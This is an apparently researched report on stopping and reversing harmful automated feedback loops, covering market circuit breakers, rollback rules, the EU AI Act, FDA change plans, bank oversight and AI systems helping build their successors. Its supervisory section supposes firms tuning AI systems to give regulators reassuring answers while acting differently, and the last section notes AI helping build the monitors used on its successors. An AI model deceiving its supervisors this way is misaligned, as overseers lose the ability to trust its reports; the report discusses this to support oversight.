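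Falling prices then triggered more sales, because some traders had left *stop orders*, which tell an exchange to sell once the price drops to a certain level. *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010) describes how one stop order for 150 contracts pushed the price from 1,062 to 1,058.25. That triggered another at 1,059, which pushed the price to 1,056. The price fell 12.75 points in about half a second.

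CME Group's exchange had a circuit breaker for cascades of stop orders. If stop orders would have moved the price of E-mini S&P 500 futures by more than six points, the exchange stopped matching orders for five seconds, but traders could still place, change or cancel most orders. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the breaker tripped at 2:45:28 p.m. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and the price rose to 1,097 within three minutes.

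One recovery cannot prove that the pause caused it, and CME had an interest in crediting the pause. By Duffy's own account, buyers had started to return just before the pause. But the regulators' slides (SEC and CFTC (2010)) also date the rebound to the pause, and many individual shares, which had no such breaker, kept falling for minutes. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on the original seller stopping. The recovery was only partial, however. The gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of waiting orders stayed much lower than before, according to FIA's *Special report CFTC and SEC hold first meeting joint advisory committee*.

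Other safeguards did little. The market-wide circuit breaker needed a 20% fall to trigger at that time of day, and the Dow fell by just under 10%. Duffy also says that the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on, which sent orders to markets with fewer buyers and made the falls worse. A breaker that covers only part of a system can shift the harm to the rest.

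The SEC soon approved a rule that halted trading in a share on all American exchanges for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports. It later replaced this rule with price bands, which prevent trades too far from recent prices, as described in WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*.

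### Four days in January 2016

China introduced a circuit breaker for its stock markets at the start of 2016. A 5% rise or fall in the main index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move halted it for the rest of the day (BOFIT, 2016). The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, when the market closed after 13 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, according to Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016).

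Critics blamed a *magnet effect*, in which an approaching halt speeds up the selling that triggers it. Once the index had fallen 5%, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell had a reason to hurry. CME's pause gave traders much less reason to rush because it locked them out for only five seconds.

The evidence for a magnet effect is mixed. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility, and that uneven information and a shortage of buyers influenced the rush near the limits. Other researchers who studied prices within the trading day found no magnet effect. Investors also had another reason to sell, because a six-month ban on sales by large shareholders was due to end on 8 January and some analysts expected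 those shareholders to sell more than 1 trillion yuan of shares (Monash Lens, *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders*, 2017). The regulator's spokesman said the breaker was not the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good (Fortune, *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*, 2016).

A similar rush can occur inside a firm. If engineers know that an error budget is nearly used up, they may hurry to release changes before the freeze.

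### Choosing a threshold

China's regulator could have tested its limits on past prices. According to BOFIT, those limits would have halted trading 20 times in the previous summer alone. An operator can test a proposed threshold the same way, then compare the harm from false stops with the harm from missed faults.

Suppose a company takes one reading from its system each day. The readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 on a normal day and on 3 when the system has a fault. The system has a fault on one day in 100. Stopping the system when it has no fault costs $20,000, and missing a fault costs $500,000. The expected results over 1,000 days are as follows.

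| Stop when the reading exceeds | False stops | Missed faults | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 157 | 0.2 | $3.3 million |
| 1.5 | 66 | 0.7 | $1.7 million |
| 2 | 23 | 1.6 | $1.2 million |
| 2.5 | 6 | 3.1 | $1.7 million |
| 3 | 1 | 5.0 | $2.5 million |
| Never stop | 0 | 10 | $5.0 million |

The best threshold is about 2. It catches roughly eight of the ten faults, but nearly three quarters of all stops are false. Staff might conclude the breaker is useless and switch it off, even though stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 20 / (20 + 500), or about 4%. If a false stop cost ten times as much, the best threshold would be about 2.7.

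The company can also make false stops less disruptive. It might pause the loop briefly when a reading crosses a low threshold, and stop it completely only if the next reading is also high. A fallback that keeps part of the service running also helps, but the company has to check how much work it can handle. If JD.com had to return to its older fraud system for a day, its analysts could get through only about a fifth of that day's cases.

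Kill switches need similar preparation. The switch should work even if the system it controls has failed, and it should stop every copy of that system. The company should name the people who may use it without further approval, and test the switch in drills. Knight had no such procedure.

### Version records and automatic gates

An operator can reverse a change only if it knows exactly what changed. If a system's behaviour also depends on instructions, thresholds, software and reference data, the operator must save those as well as the model. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) proposes strict record-keeping for AI agents that process loan applications. The underlying language model stays fixed, and the system can change only its instructions, its use of tools and the checks it runs. Every proposed change is logged with its cause and test result before it takes effect.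 Each record also contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so deleting or reordering entries leaves a trace. Limiting the possible changes might also make it easier for a regulator to approve them in advance.

An automatic gate controls which changes take effect. Akhtyamov's gate tests each proposed change on past cases with known answers. It admits the change only if it clearly reduces the kind of error it targets and introduces errors in no more than 0.5% of previously correct decisions.

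Akhtyamov tested the gate in a simulation of alerts about company owners. A change in the legal rule made the system raise too many false alarms, and a search program proposed repairs. One proposal was to stop treating an official designation, such as a place on a sanctions list, as a reason to flag an owner. On the past cases, this removed 287 false alarms and added only 4. But it would have made 864 of 6,696 correct decisions wrong, mostly by clearing owners the system should have flagged, so the gate rejected it.

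An operator who looked only at recent complaints might have accepted the change. In the simulation, analysts reviewed every alert but only 5% of the cases the system cleared, so they saw nearly all the false alarms and few of the missed cases. When Akhtyamov replaced the gate with a check for whether visible errors fell, the system accepted 550 changes, of which 309 were harmful. In 49 of 90 runs, it ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. With the gate, the system accepted 144 of 7,449 proposals, and none of the 144 were harmful.

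The last result is weaker than it sounds, because Akhtyamov checked for harmful changes using cases very similar to those the gate had used. The simulation also didn't include a language model, and its list of possible repairs always contained the correct one. The difference between the two versions is better evidence, although its size depends on how rarely analysts see missed cases.

The gate could also be too strict. When the rule change was largest, the gate blocked the correct repair in half of the runs, because random errors pushed it over the 0.5% limit. Raising the limit to 1% fixed this without letting harmful changes through. The test cases also have to reflect the new rule. When Akhtyamov left the old answers in place, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the correct repair 470 times.

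### Retraining, alerting or rolling back

An operator needs to know why accuracy fell before choosing a remedy. If a fraud detector gets worse overnight because fraudsters have changed tactics, it needs retraining. But if the cause is a supplier's data feed that has started to fill a column with zeros, retraining would teach the model to rely on false data.

Sadeghian and colleagues turn this choice into a set of rules. The system retrains only if a statistical test detects a change, at least 70% of the outcomes it would train on are known, and accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount. If the test detects a change but either of the other conditions fails, the system alerts a person and keeps the current model. During a staged release, the system rolls back the new model if it does clearly worse than the old one or worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the incoming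 data look corrupt.

The system's wait before retraining depends on what caused the rollback. If the cause was bad data, the system waits until the data have been normal for 200 consecutive cases or a long waiting period ends. Without this wait, it could retrain the restored model on the same bad data. After an ordinary failure, the wait is shorter, and the system can end it early if accuracy falls sharply.

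These rules did not produce better results overall. When retraining cost little, frequent retraining had the highest average score on every stream. When it cost more, the rules did better on four streams than frequent retraining, retraining after every detected change, or never retraining, but only within a limited range of costs. Sadeghian and colleagues designed one stream to show the value of rollback. The system did roll back on that stream, but policies that kept retraining scored higher. The rules are most useful where retraining is expensive or a bad update does lasting harm, and an operator should test both the rules and plain retraining on its own data.

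### What a rollback leaves behind

Restoring an old model leaves the data that the faulty one produced in place. Suppose the video platform rolls back after its 30-day fault, then retrains on the last 60 days of views. The excess averaged about 2.3% over the 30 faulty days, so it averages about 1.1% over the full 60 days. If the new model reproduces that average, the fault returns at slightly more than its original size. To prevent this, the platform has to exclude or correct the distorted views, which it can do only if it recorded which version of the model produced each one.

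The same instructions and settings may also produce different behaviour later. Akhtyamov notes that the supplier may have changed the language model, or a search tool may return different documents. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping to one version of the model, saving the tools' responses and regularly running a standard set of test questions.

People's circumstances do not return to normal either. A borrower whom the lender wrongly refused may have borrowed $5,000 elsewhere for a year at 20% instead of 10%, which costs about $500 more if the loan is repaid all at once at the end. The lender can find such people by running the corrected model on its stored applications and listing the refused ones that it would now accept. It can then offer these people loans, pay their extra costs and correct any information it passed to other companies. The list will not include people who gave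 up and never applied. The Dutch benefits scandal shows why this work needs its own plan and budget.

Reversing a decision can also harm someone else. After the 2010 crash, exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades they considered erroneous, according to the Lincoln Daily News. That helped people who had sold at very low prices, but a buyer who had already resold the shares might have had to replace them at a higher price. The exchanges could at least identify both sides of every trade. When a system has changed what millions of people read or which patients received treatment, the operator may be unable to restore the earlier state and has to rely more on slowing and stopping the loop.

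### Matching the remedy to the loop

| Speed of the loop | Can people undo the harm? | Cost of stopping | Remedy to use first | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Partly | Low for a short pause | Circuit breaker on every route, then a human check | Share trading |
| Seconds, with firms racing each other | Partly | High for a firm that slows down alone | A common timing rule, such as batch auctions | Competing trading firms |
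| Hours or days | Mostly | Low | Rollback first, diagnosis afterwards, and removal of distorted data | Video recommendations |
| Hours or days | Hardly | High | Cap on each change, staged release and a tested fallback | Hospital risk scores |
| Weeks or months, with quick outcomes | Mostly | Moderate | Automatic gate on updates, with an error budget | Fraud detection |
| Weeks or months, with slow outcomes | Partly | Moderate | Alert, longer intervals between updates, and compensation | Lending |
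| Years | Hardly | High, through delayed benefits | Ceiling on use that rises with evidence, starting where harm is smallest | A technology spreading through the economy |

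## Rules for systems that keep changing

A regulator who approves a medical device or a credit model examines one version of it. If the system retrains every month, the version in use a year later has been updated twelve times since that review. The regulator could insist on approving every update, but this would delay repairs along with all other changes. It could also approve the system once and leave later updates to the company, but then nobody outside the company would check for drift. Legislators and regulators have mostly looked for an approach between these two.

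### Why rules arrive late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and households depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. The American legal scholar Gary Marchant later called the growing gap between technology and law the *pacing problem*. Rasmussen had noticed the same gap in industrial safety.

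The gap can persist even after a law has passed. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply two years later. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed those rules because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The rules for credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027. A model retrained daily would go through more than 1,200 versions between the Act's entry into force and that date.

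Some people defend slow lawmaking because a rushed rule can do harm. China's regulator had to suspend its stock market circuit breaker after four days, and a statute would have been much harder to withdraw. Waiting also lets legislators learn which harms are real, and older laws apply in the meantime. The Dutch data protection authority used existing law to find that the benefits office had used nationality unlawfully. Its investigation took more than three years, so in that case a faster investigation would have saved far more time than faster legislation.

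### Approving changes in advance

Under a *predetermined change plan*, a regulator approves specified future changes to a system in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. The best-developed example comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. In 2022 Congress explicitly authorised the agency to approve such plans, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

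A company submits a predetermined change control plan together with the device, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the company will develop, test and release them, and assesses their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission for each one. Plans are available for all three main approval routes, which cover devices ranging from those that resemble one already on sale to the riskiest implants.

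Suppose a hospital monitor warns of kidney failure and catches 90% of cases. Its maker might plan to retrain it every three months on new patients. The plan would state where the data come from and which 5,000 patient records the maker sets aside for testing. It might allow a release only if the new version still catches at least 90% of cases overall and 87% in every age group. It would also explain how the maker will tell hospitals about the update and what it will monitor afterwards.

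Under the guidance, the maker must also consider the combined effect of all planned changes. This is sensible because changes that pass separate tests can do harm together, as in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users.

Plans suit changes that don't alter the device's purpose, such as improving its accuracy, accepting data from another make of scanner, or adjusting it for a particular group of patients. The maker of the kidney monitor could not use its plan to start predicting heart attacks, because that would be a new purpose. It would also need a new submission for a change that the plan doesn't describe, and normally for a change to the plan itself.

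A plan can save a lot of time. The FDA aims to decide on a routine submission within 90 days, not counting days spent waiting for the company's answers. A maker that submitted four retrained versions a year would be under review almost all the time. With a plan, a repair can reach patients as soon as it passes its tests. This shortens the decision stage of correction, but only for repairs that somebody foresaw. An unexpected fault may need a repair the plan doesn't cover, which has to go through full review.

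A plan that compares each version only with the one before can miss gradual drift, so the tests need a fixed reference. The test records should include some patients whose care the monitor did not influence, because successful treatment can hide the danger patients were in.

There is little evidence on how the plans work in practice. The FDA's guidance page gives neither the number of devices with a plan nor any results from them. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* cites audits showing that companies' past and current FDA submissions left out technical details needed to judge a model's reliability or a change to it. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging how many planned updates failed their tests, or whether patients benefited from the others.

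### What the EU AI Act requires

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to *high-risk* systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring or screening job applicants, and certain safety components of regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The *provider*, the company that develops the system or has it developed, must design it so that people can understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A firm that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

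Article 14 sets no limit on how many cases one person may oversee, even though reviewers miss more as they tire. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that it is vague about how much the overseer must understand. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has explained how to meet the requirement or who the overseer should be. McClune mentions that several contractors hired by OpenAI to grade its models' answers lost their jobs for getting AI to do the grading. A firm could technically comply with Article 14 by appointing an overseer who also hands the work to AI.

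Unlike most laws, Article 15 addresses feedback loops by name. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, its provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take measures against any such loops. The article does not specify a measurement, but an assessor could reasonably ask for the growth factor and how the provider estimated it.

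The wording is also open to dispute, since a lender might argue that a model does not "continue to learn" if staff retrain it in-house each month and release the result as a new version. And a loop can do damage without bias in the usual sense, as when a recommendation system settles on videos that are hard to stop watching. Another part of the Act may help with loops between companies. One recital, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that monitoring after sale should, where relevant, cover how a system interacts with other AI systems. An example would be two lenders whose refusals worsen each other's credit data.

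Under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system goes through a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before release and again after any "substantial modification". If a system continues to learn after release, a change to it does not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified the change at the time of the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation.

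The AI Act's approach resembles the FDA's scheme, but FDA officials read the plan for changes before the device goes on sale. Under the AI Act, the provider of a credit-scoring model carries out its own assessment. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor. A provider could therefore approve its own plan, and the authorities might not read it until something had gone wrong.

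It is also hard to say which changes are substantial. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy* points out that the Act gives no technical definition separating fine-tuning, a form of further training, from other modifications. For general-purpose models, the Commission has suggested a threshold of one third of the computing power used in the original training. Hacker and Holweg, whom the taxonomy cites, object that techniques needing little computing power can change behaviour substantially. OpenAI's first repair of GPT-4o supports their objection, since it involved no training.

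These duties take effect on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. The 2026 amendments moved the dates of Articles 14 and 15 directly. The formal date of Article 43, and of Article 73 on reporting incidents, is still 2 August 2026. But the amendments postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so neither article has any systems to apply to until the later dates. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, therefore gives the later dates for incident reporting.

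The Act will cover a system released before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A company might first sell a credit model in November 2027 and retrain it every month. If regulators do not treat retraining as a change of design, the model could stay exempt indefinitely while its behaviour moves far from the original. The company would also have a reason to avoid redesigning it, even to make it safer.

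### Deadlines for reporting harm

Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident. The Act also sets final deadlines for these reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its own deadlines, but only for developers of the largest general-purpose models.

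| Law | Event | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware |
| EU AI Act | Death | 10 days after becoming aware |
| EU AI Act | Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after becoming aware |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery |

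In the EU, the provider may send an incomplete report first, and the authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Together they may take up to 22 days, in which a deviation growing by 5% a day would nearly triple. When the two-day reporting limit applies, they have nine days, and the same deviation would grow by about half.

These deadlines all start when somebody becomes aware of the incident, so they don't shorten detection, the longest stage in the Dutch case. They may even lengthen it, because a company that monitors its system less closely gets a later deadline. Slow harm may never count as an incident. The EU definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A gradual decline in the quality of a system's decisions fits none of these until it becomes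 severe.

Article 73 also bars a provider investigating an incident from altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it tells the authorities first. If the system retrains itself, a routine overnight update could accidentally destroy evidence of those causes. The provider should therefore save a copy of the model, its data and its logs as soon as it suspects an incident, send a short first report, and then begin repairs.

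### Bank guidance that leaves out the newest models

American banks have managed the risks of their models under federal guidance since 2011. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced that guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new version recommends testing a model before its first use, monitoring it afterwards, and having it reviewed by independent experts with enough influence to get it changed. It also recommends that banks consider how models interact and whether those models rely on the same data, which could reveal some hidden feedback loops.

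Each bank decides how often to test its models, and it may use a model before testing is complete if the business need is urgent. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

The guidance leaves out generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. The agencies said they excluded both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a conventional credit model that retrains every month, but not an AI agent that reads applications and revises its own instructions. This gap is awkward because the agent can change in more ways than the credit model. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that banks will have to work out the controls themselves. However,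 the agencies expect banks' general risk management to cover these systems, and a detailed rule written in April might have been out of date by autumn.

One of the agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), partly filled the gap in November with a framework for its bank examiners that adds no new requirements. OCC (2026) calls the technology "super intelligence", following an executive order, and includes its use in credit decisions. The framework links the strength of controls to the consequences of failure, so a simple agent that can move money might need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* explains that examiners may look for records that let a bank reconstruct an agent's actions, and for procedures to suspend the agent and reverse the harm.

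Examiners' questions may matter more than the documents, because a bank preparing its answers will find out if it has never tested its kill switch. In June, unnamed sources told reporters that examiners were asking banks how they use AI in lending and whether they have kill switches, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October examiners were also asking how banks would shut down autonomous systems.

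### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments hand much of the checking to private firms. According to Bodkin and colleagues' summary of the pair's 2026 paper, governments would license private regulators and require AI developers to have one of them verify compliance. In earlier work, Hadfield and Clark explained that the government would decide what results it wants, and the private regulators would compete to find good ways of achieving them.

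A verifier with engineers inside a company could examine changes every week and adapt its tests without waiting for a new law. That would shorten the detection and diagnosis stages, but it would shorten the decision stage only if the licence let the verifier stop a release.

Developers who choose and pay their own regulators may prefer lenient ones. Before the financial crisis of 2008, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them. European makers of medical devices already hire licensed assessors, and one of these assessors certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone.

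Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government would revoke the licence of a private regulator that fails to do its job. The government would first have to notice the failure, so part of the detection problem moves from the regulator to the government.

Changing who pays the verifier may work better. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, a study of environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories chose and paid their auditors as usual. The others were randomly assigned an auditor paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Factory pollution is easier to measure than the behaviour of an AI system, but governments could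 copy the arrangement directly.

Outside verification of AI has so far been largely voluntary. Bodkin and colleagues describe one standard, AEF-1, that sets conditions for evaluators' independence and access. It does not require access to a developer's code, staff or development process, so an evaluator who meets it could still miss a fault in how the company retrains its models.

### Supervisors with live data and their own AI

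Jón Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada argue that financial authorities need their own AI systems, linked directly to those of the firms they supervise. A supervisor could use its system to query many banks' systems about how they would react to a sudden fall in prices, and find out whether they would all sell at once, instead of reading a quarterly report. This would mainly shorten the time needed to detect and diagnose problems. It might also reveal feedback loops that run through several firms, which no firm can see from its own data.

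Firms could game such a link by tuning their systems to give the supervisor reassuring answers but behave differently in the market, so the supervisor would need to compare the answers with actual trades. If the supervisor bought its AI from the same supplier as the firms, it could also share their blind spots. A supplier that knew how the supervisor's system worked could sell firms an advantage.

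Regulators have tried parts of this, but slowly. American officials took almost five months to publish their full reconstruction of the flash crash of May 2010. In 2012 the SEC ordered the industry to build a single record of all orders in US shares, but brokers did not begin reporting to it until 2020. They have until eight o'clock the next morning to report, which is soon enough to help diagnose a crash but far too late to stop one. The OCC used AI to help draft its November framework, with a person editing and approving the text, but monitoring banks in real time is much harder.

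### Central bank facilities that trigger automatically

Some financial loops stop only when someone with plenty of money intervenes. In September 2022, falling prices for British government bonds forced pension funds to find more collateral. The funds sold bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England began buying bonds on 28 September, five days after the government announcement that had set off the fall.

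Danielsson and Uthemann warn that AI could compress a financial crisis from days into minutes or hours, before a committee could meet. They propose facilities that start lending automatically under rules set in advance, which would nearly eliminate the time needed to decide and act. Unlike a trading halt, which gives people time to think, such a facility would supply the missing cash. Officials would still have to find out why the market had failed.

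Banks that know exactly when help will arrive have less reason to keep their own cash. A trader might also push a price over the trigger to profit from the central bank's response. Keeping the trigger secret would make both behaviours harder, but then people could not take reassurance from the facility before it started, and parliament would struggle to judge the rule. Central banks can limit the abuse by charging a high interest rate and demanding sound collateral, as the journalist Walter Bagehot recommended in 1873.

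Many central banks already offer a partial precedent by lending overnight to any eligible bank that asks, at a published rate and against collateral. But banks often hesitate to ask for fear of looking weak. A facility triggered automatically by a market measure would remove that hesitation, but it remains largely a proposal.

### A harmful update to a credit model

This example uses invented numbers to compare how these arrangements might work. A lender receives 2,000 applications a month from self-employed people and normally refuses 30% of them. On 1 January, a faulty update raises the rate to 35%, so the lender refuses an extra 100 people a month who would have repaid. The refusals worsen applicants' credit files and affect other lenders' decisions, and the number of extra refusals grows by 10% a month. Nobody at the lender notices, because people who are refused loans don't appear in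 its default figures.

Suppose an inspector visits once a year and last came two months before the update. The next visit is ten months away. Finding the problem in the files takes another month, and diagnosing it takes one more. The regulator then needs four months to send its findings, hear the lender's reply and issue an order, and the lender needs two months to build and test a new model. The remedy takes effect 18 months after the update.

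Under live reporting, the lender sends every decision to the regulator, whose software raises an alarm after one month. If the other stages take as long as before, the remedy takes effect after eight months. The regulator might also have the power to order an immediate return to the last properly assessed version, which would cut the decision and action stages to half a month each. After *n* months, the number of wrongful refusals is 1,000 × (1.1<sup>n</sup> − 1).

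| Arrangement | Detection | Diagnosis | Decision | Action | Total months | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual inspection | 11 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 18 | 4,560 |
| Annual inspection with rollback power | 11 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13 | 2,450 |
| Live reporting | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 1,140 |
| Live reporting with rollback power | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 330 |

Live reporting alone prevents three quarters of the harm. Deciding and acting take up six of the eight months that remain, so a quicker order would help much more than extra data. The lender would have to obey that order before a full hearing, which is unfair if the alarm is false, so the lender should get a fast appeal.

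The one-month detection time depends on the lender's size. With 2,000 applicants a month, chance alone moves the monthly refusal rate by about one percentage point, so a rise of five points stands out. With 100 applicants a month, chance moves it by between four and five points, and collecting 2,000 applications would take about 20 months. An inspector who reads individual files would probably find the fault sooner.

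Investigating false alarms also takes up the regulator's time. If it tracks 20 groups of applicants at each of 200 lenders, it makes 4,000 comparisons a month, and a threshold that chance crosses 1% of the time would produce about 40 false alarms. If the regulator only responds to rises of at least four times the usual chance variation, it would get about one false alarm every eight months and still catch this lender in the first month about 80% of the time. A recession would raise refusals everywhere, so the regulator also has to compare each lender with similar ones, though the loop may be changing their refusal rates too.

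The lender could hide the problem by offering self-employed people loans at rates they cannot afford, so the regulator needs data on the rates offered as well as the refusals. In the EU, the lender might not have to report the fault under Article 73 even if it knew about it. Wrongful refusals count as a serious incident only if they breach a law that protects fundamental rights, and such laws do not generally protect the self-employed as a group. These laws could apply if most of those refused belonged to one ethnic minority.

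A change plan could have prevented most of this harm before any regulator was involved. Suppose the plan blocked any update that changed a group's refusal rate by more than two percentage points when the lender tested it on the previous month's applicants. This rule would have stopped the January update but not the later growth, which began at only half a point a month, so the plan would also need a limit on the total change since the first assessment.

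## When AI systems help build their successors

AI companies use their own models to build the next ones. A model writes code, runs experiments and watches training runs for its developers, and the resulting model then does more of the same work. This feedback loop differs from the lender's credit model because the system also helps build the tests and monitors that people will use on its successor. No company has built a model that can design and train its successor without human help, which would be *recursive self-improvement*.

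### One turn of the loop

Research at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic consists of many small cycles. Someone has an idea for improving a model. A coding agent writes software to test the idea, launches a small training run, fixes whatever crashes and analyses the results. People decide which changes go into the main training run for the next model, which takes over as the coding agent once it is ready. At Anthropic, three unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* in The Indian Express. The loop period there may therefore be only a month or two.

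People still make the largest choices. At OpenAI they set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, the company wrote in September in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). High-level planning accounted for a tiny part of what its agents wrote. Researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month. By November this had begun to change, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Some researchers on the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One said the main idea came from a person but worked well only after Codex suggested a modification.

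Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test of this kind of judgement. The company found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, gave models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. In 64% of these cases, another model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model with this record would be useful to a researcher who is stuck, but would often make things worse if it were directing the work.

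### Is research speeding up?

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. In the second quarter, the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code is not necessarily better.

Success on real tasks is a more direct measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over.

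METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have a horizon of up to 27 hours and that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly software tasks with answers that can be checked, and the models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

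A horizon of 27 hours is hard to reconcile with agents that fail more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, though the comparison isn't exact because OpenAI's figure leaves out tasks that an agent finished after a little human help. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy problems and that forecasts based on them greatly overstate what AI can do in a real laboratory. Real research probably resembles OpenAI's tasks more than METR's, so Naam's point is a good reason not to read the time horizon as a forecast of when researchers will become unnecessary.

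These figures don't show whether the models themselves are improving faster. To find out, METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They adapted an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

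Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check the 80% figure.

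Other companies' results are less dramatic. OpenAI's version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for the industry, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

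| Models | Recent progress compared with the earlier trend | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, including unreleased models | 1.9 times as fast | METR |
| All developers, including Anthropic | 1.4 times as fast | METR |
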